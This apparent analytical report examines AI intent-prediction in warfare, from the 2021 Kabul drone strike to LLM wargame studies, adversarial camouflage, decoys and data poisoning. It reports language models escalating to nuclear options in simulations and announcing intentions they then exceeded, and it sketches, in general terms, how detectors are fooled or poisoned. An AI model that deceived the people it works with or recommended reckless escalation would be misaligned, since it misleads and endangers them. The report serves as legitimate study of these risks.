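Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that people tend to assume intention where there is none, and that simplified models can draw attention to indicators that make sense in a dataset but are irrelevant outside it.

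### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

American forces made a fatal mistake of this kind during the evacuation of Kabul. On 26 August 2021, an attack at the airport by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, American drone operators mistook a car for the next bomb and fired a missile at it.

In a press briefing in September 2021, Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), described what the Americans had seen before the strike (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, commanders at the airport and the cell directing the strike received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some of it conflicted, but a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. At 8.52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at a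 compound that the Americans believed ISIS-K planners were using, and they followed it for eight hours.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* uses press reports and the inquiry's briefing to explain what he had been doing.

| What the Americans saw | How they interpreted it | The ordinary explanation |
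|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a suspect compound | The car in the intelligence reports | The commonest type of car in Afghanistan |
| A man handing over a bag | A match with the airport attack | Ahmadi's boss giving him a laptop bag |
| Men loading containers | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
| A man approaching the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |

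A coincidence made the mistake more convincing. At about 11.20 a.m., as the men finished unloading bags and jugs from the car, the Americans received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. Many people in a large city are unloading something at any moment, but the Americans were watching this car more closely than any other.

The missile hit the car at 4.53 p.m. in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. It killed three men and seven children.

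Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official inquiry and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. He found no violation of law, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". His full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how he weighed the intelligence.

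The first step, linking the compound to ISIS-K, is still in dispute. McKenzie said the compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that rockets were launched from it less than 24 hours later. Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that suggested the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. McKenzie also said that this "was not a rushed strike", whereas Said thought the short timeline had made careful analysis difficult. Both could be right, because even eight hours of watching a car is not long enough to learn a man's routine.

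People made these inferences, and neither McKenzie's account nor the inquiry's summary attributes them to software. Software could have corrected some of the mistakes. The strike cell apparently did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was his employer's office. Software could have caught this by comparing each stop with a list of aid offices, but only if someone had put the office on the list.

Software might also have noticed the children. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but that nobody saw the child at the time. A detector can examine every frame, although small, partly hidden figures are among the hardest to find. CIA analysts working elsewhere reportedly had signs that children were there, but their warning didn't reach the strike cell in time. Shared software could have delivered it faster.

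A detector might have helped by labelling the jugs "containers" instead of "explosives", but the central mistake would have been harder to correct. A program designed to score threats would probably have added up the same Corolla, compound, bag and containers. The containers looked suspicious largely because of where the car had been that morning, so treating them as independent evidence would have counted the compound twice. Entering 60 overlapping intelligence reports as 60 separate cues would have raised the score further.

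### Guesses used as training data

To learn to recognise intent, software needs past cases labelled with what people intended. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that thoughts and opinions can be observed only indirectly, through words and actions. Developers therefore have to label the cases with a substitute, either an analyst's judgement at the time or what happened afterwards.

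A model trained on analysts' judgements will learn their mistakes. On 1 September 2021 Gen. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Kabul strike "righteous". A training record made that day would have labelled Ahmadi an attacker and his bag and water containers as signs of an attack. Some people in the military already had reason to doubt this, because analysts had come to believe within three hours of the strike that it had killed three children, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

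McKenzie withdrew the official account on 17 September, after newspapers had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. If the strike had happened in a remote valley with no reporters, the wrong label might have stayed in the database.

Outcomes are also unreliable labels for intent. A bomber who loses his nerve and goes home looks harmless in the data. If soldiers arrest a man because the software flagged him, nobody learns what he would have done. And if nobody investigates the people the software doesn't flag, its apparent successes accumulate without any record of its misses.

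Even if every label were correct, there would be few of them. Probasco and colleagues note that there have been hundreds of uprisings at most to learn from, far fewer than the records available to weather forecasters. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This works well for missiles and ships because engineers understand their physics and can test it. But a simulation of how a frightened guard decides whether to shoot includes the assumptions of whoever built it about how such guards behave, and a model trained on it will learn those assumptions.

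### New valleys and overconfident numbers

A model can also fail when it is used somewhere other than where it was trained. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If developers trained it on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. For models that predict intent, differences between people matter too. Software trained to judge the mood of social media posts in one Arabic dialect may misread posts in another.

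Suppose the team takes its software from the market to a valley where many farmers carry long tools, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. If 1 per cent of the people are still hostile, the share of flagged people who are hostile falls from about 15 per cent to 6. The screen doesn't show this drop, because the software's scores still reflect the people in its training data. An operator may notice when the software labels a goat as a truck, but he can't see from a picture that it has misjudged a farmer's intentions.

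A person in an unfamiliar place may realise that he doesn't know what he is looking at, but software usually gives an answer anyway. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the result "knowledgeless, baseless guidance".

These problems tend to make the displayed probabilities too high. The software may assume that too many people are hostile, count one cue twice or underestimate how often harmless people behave in the same way. Checking whether the probabilities are well calibrated takes many cases. A forecaster who claims to be 90 per cent sure but is right only 70 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right. He would almost never get at least 90 out of 100 right, but a team may not make 100 forecasts of intent in a whole deployment.

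More data would not remove all the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin, where someone can learn from thousands of tosses that heads comes up half the time and still not know what the next toss will be. A guard who has not decided whether to fight is similarly hard to predict, even for someone who knows him well.

### A raid can seem to prove the forecast

Suppose the software flags 100 households as hostile and is right about 15 of them, as it was about people in the market. Teams raid all 100 at night. Twelve of the hostile households fight back, but so do 34 of the other 85, because they own guns and armed strangers have broken in. If the command treats resistance as proof of hostility, it will count 46 of the software's predictions as correct, even though 34 of those households had no hostile intentions until the raid began.

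A forecast that "they will fight if we break in" might have been accurate for all 46, but that wouldn't show they were enemies beforehand. If developers then add the 46 cases to the training data, the software will learn to treat the habits of frightened families as signs of hostility. A team that had surrounded the houses and called to the occupants might have met much less resistance, which would have changed the data.

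The aftermath of the Kabul strike also seemed to confirm the target's intent. The missile caused a larger fireball than the strike cell expected, and the cell took this as a sign of explosives in the car. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

### Language models in simulated crises

Commands may also ask language models what an adversary intends. Most public tests put the models in charge of countries in a crisis, which is very different from the situations a small team faces on the ground. The tests still show whether a model gives the same advice when asked the same question twice, and whether it can predict what an opponent will do when that opponent is free to change course.

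*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which all five models escalated suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Newer models still escalate in simulations, though the results vary widely with the model and the situation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested forecasting most directly. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had made one.

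Payne scored actions on a scale from −95 for total surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude's and GPT-5.2's errors are quite small for such a wide scale, although GPT-5.2's forecasts regularly understated its opponents' aggression.

Predictions based on an opponent's past behaviour could fail badly when a game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games, with a median peak escalation of 175, but the median was 900 in games with a time limit. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and concluded from an earlier empty threat that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini also forecast restraint just before two defeats, although in one of them it had noted that its opponent's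 empty threats might be hiding a real attack. The models described past behaviour accurately, but the opponent's situation had changed. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

The same games show that one act can support two accounts of intent. Claude often went further than it had announced, and its written reasoning presented this as deliberate, but GPT-5.2 attributed the gap to "poor self-calibration".

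The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. When Claude took mid-level or high-level actions, 60 to 70 per cent were more aggressive than it had announced. These false announcements were bluffs aimed at an opponent, and their frequency does not show how often a model would give its own user false information, which is a separate danger. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models state invented facts with confidence and make up reasons for their recommendations, which tend to match what the user expects. An operator who already suspected the man at the gate could receive a persuasive explanation that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

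Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested consistency on a much larger scale. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which sells a chatbot for defence decisions. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied them to make 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. The five runs used the same wording but listed the possible answers in different orders.

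On questions about escalation, all five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. Agreement ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows random variation, so a less random setting might have produced steadier answers. But a team that asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

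Small changes to the question also affected some models' answers. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate at which DeepSeek chose nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. The increase was about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and the other five models showed no significant change. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

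The name of the country had a larger effect. Across all eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. *Managing Escalation* also describes an earlier study of older models, which were most aggressive when they played the United States. The two studies measured different actions, so the tendency has not necessarily reversed. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between countries may reflect real nuclear policy. Even so, a model advising a field team might judge the same two men differently after learning their nationality.

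*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. The models took escalatory actions in 10.7 per cent of rounds under the basic prompt and 28.6 per cent when the prompt encouraged coercion. The paper counted economic pressure and hostile rhetoric as escalation, so its figures cannot be compared with the nuclear ones.

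Together, these tests are strong evidence that a language model's advice in a crisis can change with its instructions and from one run to the next. They are much weaker evidence about accuracy, because Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to check the models against, and Payne's models were forecasting one another, not people.

### Human analysts make the same errors

People also ignore base rates, count rumours twice and misread unfamiliar customs, as the Kabul strike showed. A command choosing a tool therefore needs to know whether it would outperform the current analysts or help them do better.

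Comparisons between software and people give mixed results. DARPA's RAID software located simulated fighters more accurately than military staff did, but it was not clearly better at recognising feints. In an earlier test, cited by both Payne and Jensen et al., language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models and people behaved more alike. Both chose more severe actions in the second round of a simulation than in the first, so escalation alone does not distinguish the models from people.

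A higher test score doesn't show that targeting software would make better decisions than a soldier in the field. Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that scores 98 per cent on test pictures while a trained soldier scores 88. But the soldier also has to judge why something might be a target, and can often cope with rain on the lens or a scene unlike any in the test.

Software and people can also produce a mistake together. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computer had given the airliner a tracking number and then reused that number for a distant fighter. When someone asked about the old number, an operator correctly reported a descending fighter. The crew took this report to be about the airliner and fired on it.

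Analysts who have worked in different countries may disagree about what the water containers mean, and their disagreement is a sign that the interpretation is uncertain. That sign will rarely appear across ten tablets running the same model on the same data, because they tend to make the same errors. Two camera feeds analysed by one model are weak confirmation of each other for the same reason.

### Better probabilities, rival explanations and silence

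Developers could recalculate the probabilities for the place where a team will work. In the market example, changing the base rate from the laboratory's 50 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the displayed figure from 95 to 15 per cent. This works if the base rate and the error rates are right, but the team may have to guess them. The team could enter a low and a high estimate of the base rate and see whether the decision changes. The displayed figure is 8 per cent if the hostile base rate is 0.5 per cent, and 49 per cent if it is 5 per cent.

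Wording predictions differently could also help. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", Probasco and colleagues suggest reporting how often unrest followed in past cases with the same indicators. The operator then knows where the number came from and can ask how many cases there were and in which country. Probasco and colleagues do not report a test of whether people make better decisions with this wording.

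Checking rival explanations addresses the Kabul mistake more directly. A person or program could have had the job of arguing that Ahmadi was an aid worker and listing what would distinguish him from a bomber. His stop at the aid office would then have become important evidence. Said's inquiry recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, and he proposed red-teaming, in which someone deliberately challenges the conclusion. The U.S. Department of Defense summary gives no evidence that these procedures work. They are sensible and take few resources, but if the model that produced the first answer also argues against it, it might overlook the same things again.

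In the Greenland test, reminding the models of basic rules of international law reduced escalation from 28.6 per cent to 10.9 per cent, almost the original rate. This is good evidence that prompts can restrain a model in a game, but it doesn't show that the models became better at judging what their opponents intended.

Software could also decline to answer when the evidence is weak. Jensen and colleagues tested something close to this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 on other subjects. They often proposed combining the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with a fallback. Forcing a choice had hidden some of these qualified answers, but without correct answers for comparison, the researchers could not tell whether the models were declining to choose in the right cases.

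A simpler rule would be to ask the model several times and ignore it unless its answers agree. If the team asked five times and required all five answers to agree, it would get no answer to 57 per cent of the escalation questions. Agreement does not guarantee good advice, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

Flagging fewer people means missing more attackers. If the market software flagged only people who showed both independent cues, it would flag 106 people instead of 585, but it would miss 19 attackers instead of 10. The right balance depends on what the team does with a flag, because a team can accept many more false alarms when it responds by searching a bag than when it responds by firing a missile.

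The team also needs a plan for when the software gives no answer. On the hillside, the team can usually keep watching. In Kabul, the strike cell feared that the car could reach the airport within moments, so if the software had given no answer, people would still have had to choose between waiting and firing.

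## How an adversary can mislead field systems

Guards who think software is watching them can change their routine or fake one, which makes records of their past behavior a poor guide to what they will do next. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) distinguishes keyhole recognition, in which a person does not know that anyone is trying to infer his goal, from obstructed recognition, in which he knows and deliberately interferes. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, reports that the vast majority of methods at the time assumed the person did not know.

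### A courier and two roads

Suppose a courier drives to the compound every night by a north road or a south road, and the team can watch only one. He takes the north road on 80 per cent of nights. The team's software recommends the road he has used more often so far, or the north road if the counts are equal, and the team always obeys. The team sees him on 80 per cent of nights until he works out the rule. After that, he can avoid the team every night by taking whichever road the software does not recommend.

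A mixed strategy is a random choice with set probabilities. If the team tosses a coin each night, it will see the courier half the time whatever he does, because there is no pattern for him to learn.

| How the team chooses a road | Courier keeps to his habit | Courier knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 80% | 0% |
| Follows it on a random 70% of nights | 62% | 30% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

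Tossing a coin protects the team from a courier who has worked out the software's rule, but it makes no use of what the team knows about a careless one. It is better than always following the software only if the chance that he has worked out the rule is more than 37.5 per cent.

A courier who knows the rule can also use it to send the team to the wrong place. If he drives the north road every night for a month, the team will be on that road the night the bomb maker leaves by the south road.

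Ukraine used similar deception before it invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, so the Russians could see troops nearby and still be surprised. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) notes that Ukrainian forces had already raided the area several times and moved units up under the pretence of training or exchanging equipment. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) adds that the assault troops were ostensibly in the neighbouring Sumy region to defend it.

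Deceivers usually find it easier to support what an opponent already believes than to change his mind. In 1991 Saddam Hussein expected an American-led attack on Kuwait from the south and the sea. The coalition encouraged this belief with fake radio traffic, inflatable decoys and rehearsed landings while its main force circled through the western desert. Iraqi observers noticed extra fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tents, but their superiors dismissed these as routine, according to Small Wars Journal. Software that assigned a high enough prior probability to a southern attack would have discounted the same reports.

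### Cheap signals and the last chance to deceive

Deception weakens otherwise good evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of families with a sick animal would carry water to the shed at night, but only 5 per cent of guards would. If the hillside team initially believes there is a 60 per cent chance that it is watching a family, seeing someone carry water raises that to 96 per cent. If half of all guards would carry a bucket for show, the same sight raises it to only 71 per cent. Guards risk almost nothing by carrying a bucket, so the team should give more weight to acts that are risky to fake, such as leaving the gate unguarded.

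*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) describes how someone can choose actions that fit every goal on an observer's list. A car heading for a crossroads could be going to the vet or to the border, but the driver eventually has to turn. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) cites earlier work showing that every route has a last point at which deception is possible, and that close to the goal it is better to go straight there. A field team may therefore get a reliable forecast only when it has little time left to act.

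Much of this research assumes that the observer only watches. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) deals with an observer who can also intervene, as the team could by blocking a road.

### Decoys and staged behaviour

The best evidence on decoys comes from the war in Ukraine. In January 2026 a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, struck what looked like a Ukrainian F-16 fighter on an airfield about 200 kilometres from the front. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reported that the air intake was the wrong shape and the wings sagged, and that Rubicon admitted hitting a fake. One hit does not show how often decoys work, because decoys that the enemy ignores are rarely reported.

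Chinese manufacturers advertise inflatable aircraft and vehicles that they say produce false heat and radio signatures to fool sensors, and some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*. It is unclear how many Russia has bought. It imported at least $121.8 million worth of Chinese goods under the relevant customs code, but the code also covers camping and sports equipment.

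A decoy can be useful even if nobody fires at it. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) explains that decoys force Ukraine to spend intelligence effort checking every target. This work would burden a small team more than a headquarters. If each check took one six-minute drone pass, as in the earlier example, ten decoys would take an hour of the night.

Soldiers can fake people as well as equipment. Ryan and Singer describe how, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. Dozens of ground robots then attacked elsewhere and helped take a trench. The robots were also a surprise, so nobody can tell how much the voices contributed. In November 2026 UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described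 uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns, probably intended to fool drones with machine vision. It said there was no reliable data on whether they worked.

An adversary can defeat fixed rules by mixing real threats with fake ones. A Ukrainian commander said his side had sent hundreds of decoy drones among armed ones, according to Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*, which relays a CNN report. Russian crews waste missiles if they fire at everything, and let armed drones through if they wait until they are certain. Russia has used the same idea with its Shahed attack drones, some of which carry mock air-to-air missiles while others can reportedly carry real ones (Dagens' *Russian drones now carry fake missiles to confuse defenses*). A pilot who sees a missile under the wing can no longer tell how dangerous the drone is.

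### Altered images and signals

In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, who thought the stripes might work better than many people realised because the trucks no longer looked like the trucks in the training data. This is distribution shift that an adversary causes on purpose. Humphreys expected the benefit to be brief. Developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the software, but the Russians could then repaint the trucks, and a swirling pattern had already appeared.

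Cheaper disguises may work too. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said many image-recognition models had trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

Ukrainian analysts were more sceptical about the stripes. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* quotes the Ukrainian publication Defence Express as saying the paint would probably have little effect on a human drone operator, who might not even see it through a thermal camera. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites experts who say similar patterns on First World War ships were meant to defeat optical rangefinders and make almost no sense against machine vision. They are right about the ships, but a pattern designed to defeat rangefinders can still confuse a detector for another reason.

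The objection about human operators depends on whether they look before or after software filters the footage. Anyone can recognise a striped truck, but an operator may never see it if software chooses which clips he watches. Comparing hit rates for striped and plain trucks would help settle the argument, though neither army has much reason to publish such a comparison.

Laboratory researchers design such patterns by testing them against detectors. The vehicle camouflage in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) outperformed earlier methods in digital and physical tests. *VFACamou* (2026) reports clothing patterns that significantly reduced detection from drones while blending into the surroundings, unlike earlier patterns that people could easily spot. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable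 Image Editing* (2026) notes that detectors generally resist tiny changes to pixels and that patterns made in simulation may not work on real vehicles. Together, these papers are good evidence that detectors have this weakness, but much weaker evidence that an insurgent could exploit it against a detector he has never seen, at night and from an unknown angle.

The method behind early deepfakes might also work on radar or radio data. One program produces fakes and another tries to spot them, so that both improve. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) suggest that this method could imitate the signatures of important military targets, or fill an area with signals that neither people nor machines can interpret. This was a forecast, and they reported no trial.

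### False positions and jamming

False satellite signals can cause software to identify a person correctly but put them in the wrong place on the map. If the signals shift a drone's calculated position by 60 metres, a guard may appear in the neighbour's yard. Everyone who shares the map will see the same error, so their agreement doesn't confirm the guard's location. The team on the hillside could catch the error by comparing the map with what it can see.

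Jamming blocks signals instead of falsifying them. It's easier to notice, but it can cut the team off from anyone who might correct a false report. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine used electronic warfare to disrupt Russian command and intelligence systems during the Kursk invasion. An attacker can also disable equipment. Ryan and Singer recount that in the first hours of the 2022 invasion, Russia used a cyberattack to knock out modems on the Viasat satellite network, which served tens of thousands of people. These cases are strong evidence that an adversary can cut links in wartime, but they don't show how often false positions have misled troops.

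### Synthetic voices, faces and documents

Adm. Bradley warned in August 2026 that simple AI tools were eroding military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He told the Honolulu symposium that this would affect operations and the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an adversary, Defense One reported. His staff had played tricks on him with AI, and he said that people who were not in on them probably couldn't have told the difference. An unnamed American counter-intelligence official said cloned voices and faces could now fool even those who knew the real person best.

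These are experienced officials' impressions, and neither gave a measured error rate. A caller using a clone of an informant's voice could send a small team to the wrong compound, and voice-matching software of the kind SOCOM wants might accept the same clone that fooled the operator. A forged identity document could get a wanted man through a checkpoint. A question that only the real person can answer, like the one that identified the F-15 officer in Iran, is still a useful check, unless the adversary has captured that person or read his messages.

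Fakes also affect the background information that commands collect. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) says one system of AI agents can run thousands of false social media accounts, and such systems can produce satellite images of deployments that never happened. He argues that American planners have come to depend on online sources to understand civilian populations. Krohley, an intelligence analysis specialist who founded the firm FrontLine Advisory, wants the military to rely more on trained people in the field. His argument is plausible, but he gives no figures on how much false material has reached military systems.

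### Corrupted training data and updates

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the data that a model learns from. An adversary who could change the labels might train a detector to label a certain launcher as a fuel lorry. Someone who could replace an update on its way to the team would not need to alter the training data. Krohley calls poisoning a mounting concern in targeting but describes no case of it.

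Bradley said the Department of War and other parts of the government were spending "a good bit of time and energy" protecting data and systems against agentic attacks "that are coming". Defense One describes the worry as AI agents finding new ways to get into intelligence data and alter it. In the reported remarks, Bradley cited no attack that had already succeeded.

An adversary can affect what a model learns without breaking into a computer. SOCOM has asked for models that retrain themselves in the field, where the adversary controls part of what their cameras record. If a courier drives the north road for a month, a self-training model will learn that he always does. Geist and Blumenthal expected armies to contaminate their own signals with false features so that opponents could not collect clean examples. Having people review new training data would catch some of this, but it would slow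 retraining, and a reviewer would see nothing odd in 30 genuine pictures of a car.

### Lost and captured devices

Both sides in Ukraine learn from captured equipment. *AI implementation and booby traps* reports that Ukrainian officers at a June 2026 briefing displayed electronic and navigation modules from downed Russian drones and said their analysis showed that the drones' AI depended on foreign microelectronics. Recovered wreckage also confirmed that Shahed drones carried mock missiles. According to Channel 24's *120 мільйонів на надувні літаки й танки*, Russia has probably begun using captured Ukrainian long-range drones and could fly them over Europe under a false flag.

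An adversary who captures a tablet could learn where a team had been, whom it was watching and which informants it trusted. If the tablet was still unlocked, he might send false reports in the team's name. He could also test disguises against the detector, which would remove much of the uncertainty that makes laboratory camouflage hard to use in the field. Commercial hardware gives him another advantage, because he may already know it well. *USSOCOM racing against adversaries to weaponize commercial technology* (Taylor, 2026) describes one battlefield AI product shown at SOF Week that runs on Intel laptop chips and consumer NVIDIA graphics processors.

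### Field teams and headquarters

A disconnected device is safer from some attacks and more exposed to others.

| | Device with a disconnected team | System at headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Hard until it reconnects | Easier, because it has more connections |
| Capture | A real danger on every mission | Unlikely |
| Ways to check a report | The team's own sensors and eyes | Many sources, some open to fakes |
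| Effect of a false entry | Mostly limited to one team until it synchronises | Can reach every team that uses the data |

Ryan and Singer describe a rule named after R. V. Jones, a British scientific adviser in the Second World War. Deceiving someone becomes harder as his sources of information multiply, but controlling more of those sources makes the lie more believable. Suppose an adversary has an even chance of faking any one source. His chance of faking three independent sources is 12.5 per cent. If all three repeat one false report, his chance stays at 50 per cent, and the victim is more confident than he would be with a single source.

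Headquarters therefore has an advantage only if its sources are independent. Iraq's commanders in 1991 had true reports but explained them away. The hillside team has few sources, but one is a direct view of the compound, which is hard to alter from a distance. Krohley wants the military to let people in such positions interpret what they see, instead of treating them as sensors that collect data for others.

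### Defences and their costs

Comparing different kinds of sensor is the most direct defence against decoys and paint. A thermal camera might expose an inflatable truck with no engine heat, and a radio receiver might find no signals from a supposed command post. But each sensor adds weight and uses battery power, and a decoy with a heater and a transmitter could pass both tests. Geist and Blumenthal add that software for combining sensors depends on its built-in assumptions. If it assumes that anything warm that transmits is a vehicle, a third matching signal will make the wrong identification look more certain.

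A digital signature lets a device check that a file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. This would stop most forged updates, but it doesn't show that the contents are true, since someone may in good faith sign a photograph of a plywood decoy jet. Signatures are also less effective offline, because if an adversary captures an unlocked tablet, disconnected teams will go on accepting messages signed with its key until they hear that the tablet is lost.

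An adversary who captures a tablet can block remote erasure by switching off the tablet's radio or putting it in a metal box, so that the erase command can't reach it. The tablet could instead erase itself if nobody entered a code for 12 hours, but a team that was pinned down and missed the deadline would lose maps it still needed. Encryption helps if the tablet is locked when it is captured.

Models can also allow for deception. DARPA's RAID software had a module for this, but it missed more than half of the feints in its test. Raising a model's estimate of how often people deceive can also put innocent people at risk. In the animal shed example, software built on the false assumption that half of all guards would fake the water would put the chance that a real family is harmless at 71 per cent instead of 96 per cent, and the team might raid their house.

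People can often see through a disguise that fools software, as they can with the zebra trucks, but they can't check everything. An adversary may also want them to be too suspicious. Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that makes an opponent sure of something false from deception that only leaves him unsure. They also cite a CIA maxim that people often disbelieve intelligence that seems unusually lucky, even though genuine leaks often happen in improbable ways. People might therefore dismiss a real recording of the bomb maker announcing his departure.

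An adversary can defeat a warning system without damaging it by making the team distrust it. If he triggers nine false ambush alerts in a week, the team may ignore the tenth, which is real. But if the team called off its mission after every alert, he could stop any raid by triggering a false one. A short halt to look from another angle would disrupt the mission much less, so the team could do this after every alert even if nine in ten were false.

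## How operators rely on machine advice

Operators can trust software too little, as when a team ignores a real ambush alert after nine false ones. They can also trust it too much and accept its output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. This can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it.

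The team leader on the hillside would make an error of commission if he treated a farmer as a guard because the tablet labeled the farmer's shovel "rifle". The team would make an error of omission if it missed a man lying on the roof because the tablet showed nothing there and nobody looked. Rejecting good advice is the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

It is not always clear which mistake people have made. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, count the Vincennes disaster as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces it to how officials and contractors developed the software. Ding's explanation is more convincing, because a tracking number had been reused and the crew received a true report about the wrong aircraft,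 an error they would not have discovered by trusting the computer more.

### Pressure, boredom and rank

Time pressure encourages people to accept a tool's advice because checking it takes time. It also leads them to look only where the tool has pointed, so they miss more of what it left out. Someone who already distrusts the tool will probably stick to their first impression and reject good advice as well as bad.

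A heavy workload has similar effects, and having too little to do is also dangerous. After American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the general responsible for their training centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, answers in *Patriot Wars* that nobody should expect them to stay alert that way. Boredom mainly causes errors of omission, and a team that has watched a compound all night is also tired.

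A more accurate tool can make people less careful. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 20 recommendations.

Rank can make a team more likely to trust a tablet's advice too much or too little. If the leader has already accepted the advice, a junior operator who doubts it has to contradict the leader too. A leader who dismisses the advice may also dismiss a sergeant who agrees with it. Losing that second opinion matters because nobody outside the team is left to object.

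### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

The largest experiment on this subject in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

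In most rounds, a teammate then offered advice, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly chose whether the advice was right.

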